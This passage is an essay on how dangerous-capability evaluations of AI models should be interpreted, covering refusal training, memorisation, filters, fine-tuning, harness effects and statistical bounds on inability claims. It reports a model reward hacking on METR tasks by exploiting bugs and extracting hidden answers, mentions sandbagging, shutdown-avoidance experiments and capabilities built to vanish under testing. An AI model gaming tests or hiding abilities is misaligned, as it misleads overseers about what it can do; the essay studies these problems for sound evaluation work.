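Models usually learn to refuse dangerous requests through training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is adjusted to give more of the kind they prefer. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly changes how often the model tries, not how often it succeeds when it does. The training alters the model relatively little, a small amount of further training can undo it, and the right prompt can get around it. If a model attempts only two of 100 dangerous requests and succeeds at both, an ordinary test gives it a score of 2%. On their analysis, only the attempts count, so its success rate is 100%, though two attempts are very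 little evidence.

Borsboom's rule leads to the same conclusion. If the model refuses everything, variations in its ability can't affect the score, so the test isn't a valid measure of that ability.

A harder case is a model that refuses so perfectly that no prompt can make it try. Harding and Sharadin admit that many people would say such a model had lost the ability, although it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers know this problem from a case that Kittle adapts from Keith Lehrer, in which Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would easily succeed if he tried to take one from the bowl, but he is unable to try. It seems wrong to say that he can take one.

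Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt a repair from Mandelkern and colleagues, on which a person is able to bring about a result only if some action open to him would lead to it if he tried that action. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest that how open an action is depends on how likely the model is to produce text that amounts to it. Neither Larry nor the perfect refuser has such an action, so both are unable. Kittle argues that the repair doesn't work for people and that philosophers should give up this kind of analysis. He also points out that a particle detector is able to detect a particle and an asteroid can cause a mass extinction, though neither tries to do anything. Harding and Sharadin's thin notion of trying is meant to cope with things that aren't agents, but they considered the repair because of Larry's problem.

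Under the repaired definition, a model that always refuses to explain an attack counts as unable to explain it, even if anyone with its weights could remove the refusals in an afternoon. Its developer could truthfully report an inability, but the report would offer little assurance of safety if somebody stole the model.

### A model that recites

Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He has seen all these vases before and memorised the labels, so he can recognise them but can't detect forgeries. Models can likewise memorise answers to test questions that appeared in their training data. Harding and Sharadin cite research which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of cause-and-effect pairs used to test causal reasoning.

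Suppose a model has memorised instructions for making a weapon. It can recite them, but if somebody changes the equipment or asks about a missing ingredient, it produces the same text or nonsense. Its output does not change with the details of the problem, so it isn't directed at working out how to make weapons. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model lacks the general ability, and a safety report could truthfully say so, even though a terrorist with the right equipment would need only the recited instructions.

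They describe this as a "deployment-specific" ability. Kevin could earn a living at an auction house that deals only in vases he has already seen, because he has the ability in that setting. The model likewise has the ability wherever people ask only for what it has memorised. They also note that the reliability required may depend on the danger, and that for some harmful outputs a single success may be too many.

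Test designers usually treat memorised answers as contamination and write new questions to exclude them. This makes sense for testing whether a model can reason about biology, but it may hide the model's ability to give someone a dangerous recipe it has memorised. The curve that Voudouris and colleagues recommend has the same weakness. A model can reproduce a memorised recipe while failing at similar tasks, so evaluators who extend a smooth curve from harmless tasks would miss it. Developers therefore need to search for known dangerous texts separately from any test of general ability.

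### Masks and finks

Content filters raise a different problem, involving what philosophers call "masks". A fragile glass wrapped in enough padding will survive a blow, but the glass itself is no tougher. The padding masks its fragility by preventing it from breaking.

Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that catches every harmful output of a certain kind. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability and lacks only the deployment-specific one. Kittle discusses a human case, taken from Ann Whittle, in which Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair while a child drowns. Ben can't save the child, but in another sense he clearly can still swim. A company that says its chatbot "cannot" help with an attack because of a filter is using the word in the sense in which Ben cannot save the child. The claim may be true, but it stops being true when somebody removes the filter.

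Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a glass in a protective box, and warn evaluators not to measure the two together when they mean to measure only the glass. They think the box matters too. Customers receive the model with its filter, so every evaluation should cover the combination. But a strong enough shake can break a glass inside its box, and evaluators will have a better idea of how strong that shake must be if they have studied the glass and the box separately.

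A "fink" changes the disposition itself at the moment of testing. The standard example comes from David Lewis's 1997 paper on "finkish" dispositions, which Voudouris and colleagues cite. A sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will toughen it the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if struck, so the simple definition of fragility gives the wrong answer.

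A developer could give a model a finkish capability, one that testing removes, by making the model lose its dangerous knowledge as soon as anyone trains it further. A tester who relies on fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities would then find nothing, although the original model would have answered the right prompt. Sandbagging is more like a mask, because the test causes the model to hide the ability but doesn't remove it.

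Finks can also work in reverse. Philosophers imagine a dead wire with a device attached that makes it live whenever someone is about to touch it. Anyone who touches the wire will get a shock and wrongly conclude that it was already live. Fine-tuning can mislead evaluators in the same way if it teaches the model the ability they were looking for.

Lewis proposed asking what the glass would do if it kept its present internal properties for long enough after the blow. This gives realists another reason to want a causal basis, because they need to know what has to stay the same during the test. For a model, the obvious candidate is its parameters, or weights, which fine-tuning changes but a new prompt does not.

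### Whether a fine-tuned model is the same model

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its parameters and architecture. They treat the prompt, filters and other surrounding software as background conditions. They regard this division as largely a convention, and suggest that evaluators count whatever stays fixed across all the tests as part of the model. If the software around a model becomes complicated enough, they are willing to call the combination a new model.

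On this view, fine-tuning produces a second model. Harding and Sharadin think this is the only principled position, because fine-tuning differs from the original training only in degree. If a model fails a task and its fine-tuned successor passes, the successor has the ability, but it doesn't follow that the original did. If the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training, however, they count the success as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability too. They also suggest that the amount of computing power needed could measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

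Developers rarely distinguish models this strictly in their reports. The "helpful-only" variant of Claude Opus 5 that ran the influence campaign was trained differently from the model on sale, so by this standard it was a different model. Its high scores are good evidence about the model on sale because the two are closely related, but applying them to that model takes an extra inference, which is easy to miss because they share a name.

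The same goes for the standard inability argument's premise that a system fails its proxy tasks even after fine-tuning. This premise covers a whole family of models. Let F(M, k) be the set of all models that somebody could make from model M with at most k of further training, where k could be an amount of money or computing power. "M cannot do this, even after fine-tuning" then means that no model in F(M, k) can do it under any background conditions. A tester who fine-tunes M three times has examined only three members of the family.

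The limit k is essential because, with an unlimited budget, somebody could overwrite everything M had learned and train it again from scratch. The family would then include every model of the same size and design, regardless of M's own abilities. An inability claim that covers unlimited fine-tuning is therefore a claim about what anyone could ever teach a network of that design.

Which family of models matters depends on who might misuse the original. A customer who can change only the prompt has one model to work with, while a thief with the weights can use any member of F(M, k) that he has the resources to make. Voudouris and colleagues say that no choice of what to measure is correct for every purpose, and that evaluators should make their choice explicit. For safety, the family of models a thief could make usually deserves more attention than whether the original model "really" had the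 ability, because the thief can use whichever model has it.

### What realism buys and what it costs

Realism makes it easy to explain how a test can be wrong. A model that refuses to answer scores below its actual ability, and a model that has memorised the questions scores above it. If the test defined the capability, bad luck or a clerical mistake could still make a score wrong, but the test itself could never be wrong.

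It also gives evaluators a reason to extrapolate. If θ and the number of steps cause success on both harmless and dangerous tasks, then results on the harmless tasks should help predict results on the dangerous ones. Without an assumption like this, evaluators can't use a curve fitted to harmless tasks to predict performance on a different kind of task.

Treating capabilities as real dispositions also improves comparisons between models. Suppose model A scores 60% with one prompt and 40% with another, while model B scores 50% and 70% with the same prompts. Evaluators who use only the first prompt will rank A higher. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison should use the conditions in which each model does best, provided it is really attempting the task, and this puts B ahead by 70% to 60%. But each figure is only the best score found so far. If a company spends six months looking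 for good prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, the gap in scores may reflect the difference in effort more than any difference between the models.

The main drawback of realism is that realists may be unable to check their claims. Their claims require that the capability exists and affects the scores, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that the theory needed to support this is mostly missing. When realists claim that a model lacks a capability, the inability must also hold under conditions that nobody has tested. An evaluator who reports only the results under a stated protocol doesn't have to show either of these things.

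Realists also cannot assume that a test that works for people will measure the same thing in a model. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare giving human tests to AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

They show that such a test can easily mislead. On a common personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, human averages fall between about 2.9 and 3.7. Some items are reverse-scored, so an answer of 4 counts as 2. A model that answers 4 to everything will average 3 on a scale with equal numbers of regular and reversed items, and will seem to have a normal human personality.

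Sühr and colleagues ask evaluators to check for measurement invariance, which they write as F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y). X is the answers, ξ is the trait, y is a particular level of it, and g is the test-taker's group. F gives the probabilities of the possible answers. The equation holds if people or models with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they come from. If it fails when humans are compared with language models, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, if they have it at all.

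The same doubt applies to safety cases that conclude a model can't do hard tasks because it failed easier ones. A chemistry student who can't balance an equation is unlikely to design a new compound, because people generally learn the easier skill first. Models may learn the skills in another order, so failure at the easy task is much weaker evidence that they will fail at the hard one.

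## Capabilities as summaries of test behaviour

Evaluators who find the realist's assumptions too strong can treat a capability as a summary of how a model behaves in tests. The strictest version of this idea came from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every existing gauge broke down at such pressures, so he had to keep devising new ones and ask what it meant to say they all measured pressure.

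### One concept for each procedure

In 1927 Bridgman wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning mainly the steps people take to measure it. People measure a football pitch with a tape and the distance to the moon by timing light's trip there and back. Bridgman counted these as two concepts of length. He accepted using one name for both if the procedures give the same numbers wherever both are possible, but he considered this a convenience, not proof that they measure one thing.

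Bridgman also thought that any detail of a procedure might matter. To measure a moving tram, somebody has to board it with a metre stick, and he asked whether it made a difference if that person jumped on from behind or let the tram pick him up in front. He thought only experiments could answer such questions. AI evaluators likewise need experiments to find out whether rewording a prompt will change a score.

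The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) sets out the main difficulties, including the realist objection that a test can't be wrong about a concept it defines. The philosopher Carl Hempel complained that concepts would multiply until nobody could manage them. An evaluator with five prompts, four sets of tools and three token budgets would have 60 hacking capabilities to report, and a result for one would imply nothing about the other 59. It is also unclear what counts as an operation. The physicist Henry Margenau argued that Bridgman's rule is trivial if operations include reasoning and calculation, and too restrictive if they include only laboratory work. AI evaluators face this problem whenever somebody has to judge whether an answer is a success.

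Bridgman came to dislike the doctrine, and said in 1953 that he had created a Frankenstein. Psychologists kept a milder version, in which an operational definition is a tool that researchers can revise.

Josiah Wedgwood's method of measuring heat shows why a milder version might be needed. In the 18th century, the potter measured the heat of his kilns, where ordinary thermometers fail, by how much pieces of clay shrank. He later converted his scale to Fahrenheit and got 21,877 degrees for one furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that such figures had to be wrong, because anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew how soon silver melts once it is red-hot. Daniell was judging the procedure by other things people knew about heat, which a strict operationalist has no reason to do.

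### Using a theory without believing it

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered a less restrictive view in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that scientists can accept a theory because it fits everything observable, without believing its claims about things nobody can observe. Unlike a strict instrumentalist, he takes theories literally, so "Electrons exist" is either true or false, but a physicist can use electron theory every day without deciding which. An evaluator could likewise use estimates of "hacking ability" to plan tests and predict scores without deciding whether the model contains any such thing.

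Fitting the observable facts is still a demanding standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), a theory must fit every observable event that ever happens, including events nobody observes. Anyone who accepts "this model cannot hack a company" on these terms must believe that no actual attempt will succeed, whether in a laboratory or in a criminal's flat.

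Gideon Rosen pointed out that the evidence so far supports "this theory fits everything seen to date" just as well as "this theory fits everything there will ever be to see". A cautious person might therefore believe only the weaker statement. Van Fraassen and Bradley Monton replied that a scientist who aimed only to fit past observations would have no scientific reason to run a new kind of experiment. Likewise, an evaluator who aimed only to summarise past failures would have no reason to try another prompt.

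Realists ask why a theory would predict so well if it were not true. Van Fraassen answers that theories compete and scientists drop the ones that fail. This explains why the surviving theories have good records, but not why they should keep predicting correctly, which is what a company about to release a model needs to know.

If the company keeps the model private, nobody outside will attempt an attack with it, so "no actual attempt will succeed" is true whatever the model can do. The company therefore also has to consider what people would do with the model if they had it. Van Fraassen thinks the truth of such statements depends on what the speaker holds fixed. "If Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion" is true if the speaker holds fixed that the fuse leads to the gunpowder, but false if the speaker instead holds fixed that Tom is careful and would disconnect the fuse first.

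On this view, nobody can call "the model would succeed with a better prompt" true or false until the budget and tools are specified. James Ladyman objected to a related part of van Fraassen's account. He argued that research cannot establish what people would observe in cases that never arise unless scientific laws describe real features of the world. A realist about capabilities can make much the same argument about attacks that nobody attempts.

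### Meaning from a network of relations

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) applies this caution to language models. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet say what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. He thinks talk of capabilities is still worth keeping because it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do.

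Freiesleben mainly objects to Borsboom's requirement that an attribute exist and cause the scores. A defender of that requirement could look for the capability inside the model, but researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. The defender could refuse to speak of models' capabilities, which Freiesleben thinks would be too restrictive. Or the defender could say that a capability is just the behaviour, but then it no longer causes the scores, since a model's answers to one test do not cause its answers to another.

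These arguments show only that realists lack evidence for inner causes, which may still exist. They are also weaker against Voudouris and colleagues, who think evaluators can measure a disposition without knowing the mechanism behind it.

Freiesleben prefers an approach that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. On this approach, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a set of expected relations between capabilities, tasks and scores. Researchers first write down these relations. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. They then build a test for each narrow task, combine the task scores into a weighted average, and check whether the results across many models match the expected relations. If they don't, the researchers have to revise the tests or the network.

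For hacking, a network might predict that models which find more software flaws also get further in simulated attacks. If a new model was excellent at finding flaws but scored zero in the attacks, evaluators would have reason to distrust the zero. This check works only if some models have succeeded in the attacks, because a score that is always zero can't correlate with anything.

Borsboom and colleagues wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that real causes would produce correlations too, so a realist should at least want the network to fit the data. He also accepts that revising a network changes the meaning of the construct. That may be harmless in research, but a developer could use the same freedom to redefine "offensive cyber capability" after an unwelcome test result.

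Another realist objection draws on *The Evaluation Trap* (2026), which argues that a system with a genuine ability and one that merely approximates it look the same under a benchmark's own conditions and differ only outside them. An instrumentalist can reply that this would still be a difference in behaviour, so evaluators should test more widely. But if the ability is dangerous, the behaviour that reveals the difference may be a real attack.

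### Definitions that include the protocol

Some AI researchers now include the test conditions in the definition of capability. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". He makes no claims about what happens inside the model, because several incompatible accounts could fit the same outputs. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, distinguish competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Hoscilowicz's definition excludes any competence that does not appear under some protocol.

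His experiment concerns tendencies, but it shows how much a protocol can affect results. He gave the open model Qwen3-30B Instruct 76 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown. When he added a short instruction that put finishing the task first, a second model judged that about 82% of the answers showed such behaviour. When he instead told the model to be transparent and accept being overruled, the figure was about 3%.

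*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines capability as the targets a system can reach within set limits on its work and its input. By this definition, raising those limits can increase a system's capability without any change to the model. *Position* (2025) points out that some statistical methods report a model's average score, that others estimate which skills it has mastered, and that the results are not directly comparable.

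In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim which leaves out how researchers elicited the behaviour is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". They examined academic papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of the test. Among full papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether that feature was on.

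Small disadvantages can add up. In one of Gringras and Salahshoor's illustrations, nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 5%, leaving 63% of what it could have shown. With a 10% reduction from each, 39% remains. They warn that real settings interact and can offset one another. They did not rerun any of the studies, so they don't know how many of the reported failures would disappear with a newer model or better settings.

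A realist can agree with all of this. Someone who reports the boiling point of water without the air pressure has left out something important, whether or not boiling points are real.

### One inability claim, written three ways

Consider again the claim that a model cannot break into a company's network, and suppose that it rests on 20 failures in March, one for each of 20 small simulated networks. An operationalist would write:

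"In March the model made one attempt at each of these 20 networks, using this prompt, a command line and a web browser. It reached the objective in none of them."

An instrumentalist who cares about prediction would write:

"Until the end of September, data analysts using this model with ordinary prompts and the tools now on sale will break into networks like these in fewer than 1% of attempts."

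A realist would write:

"The model lacks the ability to break into networks like these, which is why it failed all 20 times."

Anyone who accepts one of these statements can draw different conclusions about attempts that nobody has tested:

| | Operationalist | Predictive instrumentalist | Realist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other prompts | Nothing | Ordinary prompts will rarely work | No prompt will work unless it supplies what the model lacks |
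| Other tools | Nothing | Tools now on sale will rarely be enough | No tool will work unless it supplies what the model lacks |
| Other users | Nothing | Data analysts will rarely succeed, but professionals might | Nobody will succeed without doing the missing part themselves |
| Later dates | At most, that the same test would give similar results | The forecast holds until the end of September | The model will go on failing for as long as its weights stay the same |

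The realist's version would be the most useful to a developer, but the only evidence for any of the three versions is the 20 failures. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) express the relation between scores and inferences as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is further assumptions, and I is the inference. The scores are the same in all three cases, so a stronger inference needs stronger assumptions.

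Even an inference to similar new tasks needs assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka list sufficient conditions: the model has not trained on the test questions, the questions are a random sample of the tasks that matter, and there are enough of them. Twenty networks that a tester built by hand are not a random sample of company networks. The instrumentalist's forecast also needs assumptions about what analysts will try, and the realist's claim needs an argument that only a lack of ability explains the failures.

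### Eleven hours, 71 or more than 270

In June 2026 METR tried to measure how long a programming task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and worked out the task length at which it would succeed half the time. This length is METR's usual measure, the 50% time horizon.

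METR (2026) found that the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. When such attempts were counted as failures, as METR normally does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

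A realist would say that there is a correct figure, the horizon the model would have if it attempted every task by the rules, and that METR did not find it. Counting all the cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed all of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success assumes that it would have solved them all. The correct figure therefore probably lies between 11.3 hours and the figure above 270 hours. METR could narrow this range by fixing the bugs and running the tasks again.

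An operationalist would say that METR's three scoring rules measured three different quantities, and that each figure is correct for its own rule. An instrumentalist who cares about prediction would first ask what the figure is for. An employer who wants working software should count cheating attempts as failures. A security team may care more that those attempts show the model can find and exploit flaws in the system around it.

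*From Grind to Grasp* calls a test "sound" if every output that passes it meets the intended goal. METR's tasks were not sound for this model, because it could pass some of them without doing the work.

METR said that none of its figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. A strict operationalist could not say this, because on that view each number is just what its procedure produced. Other instrumentalists could, because a figure that changes more than twentyfold with the scoring rule is a poor guide to anything else. METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is close to Freiesleben's method, because METR judged a doubtful score by how the model performed elsewhere.

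### Two scores for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and it scores models partly on how few moves they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best results for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

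The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the harness with OpenAI's features with reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort.

Bridgman would have given these scores different names, because the two procedures give different results on the same games. ARC Prize does something similar by publishing both scores, clearly labelled. It says the standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

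A realist can also accept both figures. A woman may run a mile in six minutes in running shoes and nine in wellington boots, and both are facts about her. The 99.9% figure better describes what OpenAI's customers can get from Astra, since they don't have to use the standard harness. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing Astra with a rival tested in that harness.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same comparison. Both numbers were accurate, but comparing them was a mistake because they came from different tests.

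OpenAI had already complained about Sol's score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers say they were puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. Like Daniell with his silver, they doubted the measurement because of what they knew from elsewhere. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize later found a large effect of the same kind with Astra.

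### When the model passes a month later

On the official leaderboard for one of those games, no leading model had solved any level beyond the first. Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI changed the settings. A puzzle game poses no danger, but the same thing could happen with a safety report. Suppose a developer reports in March that its model failed to break into any of the 20 networks. In April, an outsider gets the same model into several of them by using software that gives it a better memory.

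If the developer made the operationalist's statement, it is still true, because the model did fail in March with that prompt and those tools. No later success could prove the statement wrong, and the developer would be at fault only if it had described the test inaccurately. But the statement also gave no assurance about what the model could do in April. A developer who says "we only described our test" cannot also have relied on that description when deciding to release the model with fewer safeguards.

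If the developer made a forecast that covered the outsider's methods, the forecast failed. One failure is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since even well-calibrated forecasts made with 95% confidence fail about one time in 20. If four out of 20 such forecasts fail, the chance of that happening by bad luck is under 2%, assuming the forecasts are independent. They may not be, since a developer's tests often share flaws. Building up such a record would also take years, and a single failure could be disastrous if the forecast concerned a biological weapon.

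If the developer made the realist's claim, the outsider has shown that the claim was already false in March, provided that the weights have not changed and the new software didn't supply the missing skill. The developer may have had good reasons for the claim, but it was wrong about its own product and should review every decision that relied on the claim. This seems to hold developers to a higher standard, but a developer could argue that the model and the memory software together make a new system, and that the model alone lacks the ability. It could cite Harding and Sharadin, who are willing to count a sufficiently complicated combination as a new model.

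An instrumentalist can reply that accountability depends on what a developer commits itself to in advance. The report in March should limit its forecast as precisely as the completed claim about the data analyst did, and specify what result would count against it. An outsider who succeeds within those limits then refutes the forecast, and nobody has to decide whose ability was responsible. People can also recognise a careless forecast without a theory of capabilities. If a company sells a chatbot that remembers its reasoning but bases a safety claim on tests that delete that reasoning, the company has ignored something it knew about its own product.

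The weakness of this reply is that the developer writes the forecast and can make it so narrow that nothing is likely to refute it. Regulators could specify the attackers, tools and period a forecast must cover, and forbid the developer from redefining its terms afterwards. An instrumentalist has to admit that the forecast gives no guidance about an attack outside those limits. A realist could say that the model either has the ability or lacks it, but would need more than 20 failures to say which.

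## How much a run of failures can show

If 20 failures are too few to show that a model cannot break into a network, the number needed depends on how small a success rate the developer has to rule out.

### What 50 failures rule out

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p each time it attempts a task, and the attempts are independent. It will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of failures takes a lot of luck. Evaluators usually refuse to believe in luck that had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the largest p they still consider possible is the solution of

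(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 50 failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 5.8%. If the true rate were 5.8% or more, a run of 50 failures would happen at most one time in 20. This doesn't mean the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower than 5.8%, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

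An attacker may make more attempts than the tester did. At a success rate of 5.8%, all 50 attempts in a run fail about 5% of the time, so 100 attempts would all fail with probability 0.05², or 0.25%, and the attacker would succeed at least once with probability 99.75%. The true rate may well be zero, but 50 failures can't distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

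Doctors have the same problem when they estimate the risk of an operation that has not yet killed anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons use 3/n as the approximate upper bound on the risk after n operations without a disaster, as long as n is more than 30. By the same rule, bounding an AI's success rate on a task at 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row (the exact figure is 2,995).

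| Failures without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The completed claim about the data analyst required a success rate below about one in 390. To support that, the developer would need about 1,170 failures in a row. At $50 an attempt, these would cost more than $58,000, while the analyst's whole budget was $1,000.

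### Deciding when to stop

These bounds assume that the tester chose the number of attempts in advance and counted all of them. Suppose the tester instead blames each success on a bug and starts counting again, until there are 50 failures in a row. A model with a 5.8% success rate has about an 80% chance of producing such a run within 500 attempts. When the results influence when testing stops, testers need intervals that allow for this. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calls these intervals confidence sequences.

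Testers can also plan to stop early. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible success rates after every attempt. Suppose a 10% success rate would be unacceptable and 1% would be fine. A failure is 1.1 times as likely at the lower rate (0.99/0.90), and a success is ten times as likely at the higher one. Starting from 1, the tester multiplies by 1.1 for each failure, divides by ten for each success, and stops when the ratio reaches 19 to 1 in favour of either rate. This keeps the chance of wrongly choosing either rate to about 5%. If the model never succeeds, the test takes 31 failures. If it succeeds once before the test ends, the test takes 56 failures. Choosing between 1% and 0.1% takes 326 failures even if the model never succeeds.

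Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this method to inability claims in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They ask when a tester can conclude that a model's success rate is below a stated safety threshold. They find that if the capability is absent, the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-length test with the same guarantees.

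They also correct for testing several capabilities at once. If a developer runs ten tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a capability absent, the chance of at least one mistake can reach 40%. The simplest correction is to cut each test's chance of error to a tenth, or 0.5%. For a threshold of 0.1%, this raises the number of failures needed per capability from 2,995 to about 5,300.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations were underpowered, meaning that they had too few trials to support their negative findings. For example, a test with 50 attempts cannot show that the success rate is below 1%, even if every attempt fails. Whether an evaluation is underpowered depends on the threshold, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi had to infer thresholds from the accompanying policy claims, which did not state them. A developer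 could dispute an inferred threshold but would need to state the correct one to do so.

### A thousand attempts at 20 networks

A developer short of tasks can't make up for the shortage by repeating the ones it has. Suppose the model can break into 10% of company networks, and gets into those every time it tries. Even if the developer picked its 20 simulated networks at random, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the model can't enter any of them, however many attempts it makes. After 50 failed attempts at each, the formula for 1,000 failures would give a bound of 0.3%, although the model's true success rate across company networks is 10%.

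Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ measures how alike the results on one task are. Every attempt counts in full if ρ is 0, and all the attempts at a task count as one observation if ρ is 1. Miller (2024) explains this for groups of related questions in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured ρ values between 0.59 and 0.95 for models on a programming benchmark. If ρ is similar for hacking, the 1,000 attempts count as between 21 and 33 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 9% to 13%. This is a rough approximation, but it shows that repeating the tasks added little evidence.

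A developer whose model has never succeeded can't estimate ρ from that model's results, because they don't vary. The developer would have to borrow an estimate from models that sometimes succeed. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) takes a similar approach to benchmarks whose problems come from only a few sources, using variation from outside the set of problems tested. The 20 networks may also come from only a few sources. If an engineer built them from four templates, there may be only four distinct tasks.

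Repeating the runs is useful if the developer wants to know only about these 20 networks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean. An inability claim nearly always concerns the wider population, so the developer needs to test more networks.

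Even failures on many different tasks may not be enough to show that a model lacks a capability. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) describes a program that answers 1 to inputs in one hidden block and 0 to all others. If there are about 1.1 trillion inputs and the block contains a million of them, a tester who tries 100,000 inputs has at most a 9% chance of hitting it. A tester who misses the block sees only zeros, as they would if the program had no hidden block. Knowing that the program is simple doesn't help, because two comparisons are enough to define the block.

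Random sampling can still show that the block is a small share of all inputs. That is reassuring if users choose inputs at random, but an attacker will look for the ones that work. Wu and colleagues conclude that testers can rule out such exceptions only if they know some structure connecting the inputs they tried with the ones they didn't. For some simple classes of program, any mistake shows up on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests will find it. Voudouris and colleagues' curves would provide such a structure for capabilities, if someone could establish that models follow them.

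### How far a null result should change anyone's mind

A bound says which success rates remain possible. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a null result should change someone's beliefs. Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often a model produces harmful output, an elevated rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s. The likelihood ratio of a null result is the probability of seeing no harmful output at the elevated rate, divided by the same probability at the acceptable rate:

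Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. AdvBench, for example, is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a null result on AdvBench has a ratio of 0.07, and someone who began with even odds should lower the chance of the elevated rate from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance falls only to 44%.

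This evidence is weak partly because it is hard for any test to distinguish a rate from half that rate. Comparing a model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time with one that never does would give a ratio of 0.59, which is still weak evidence.

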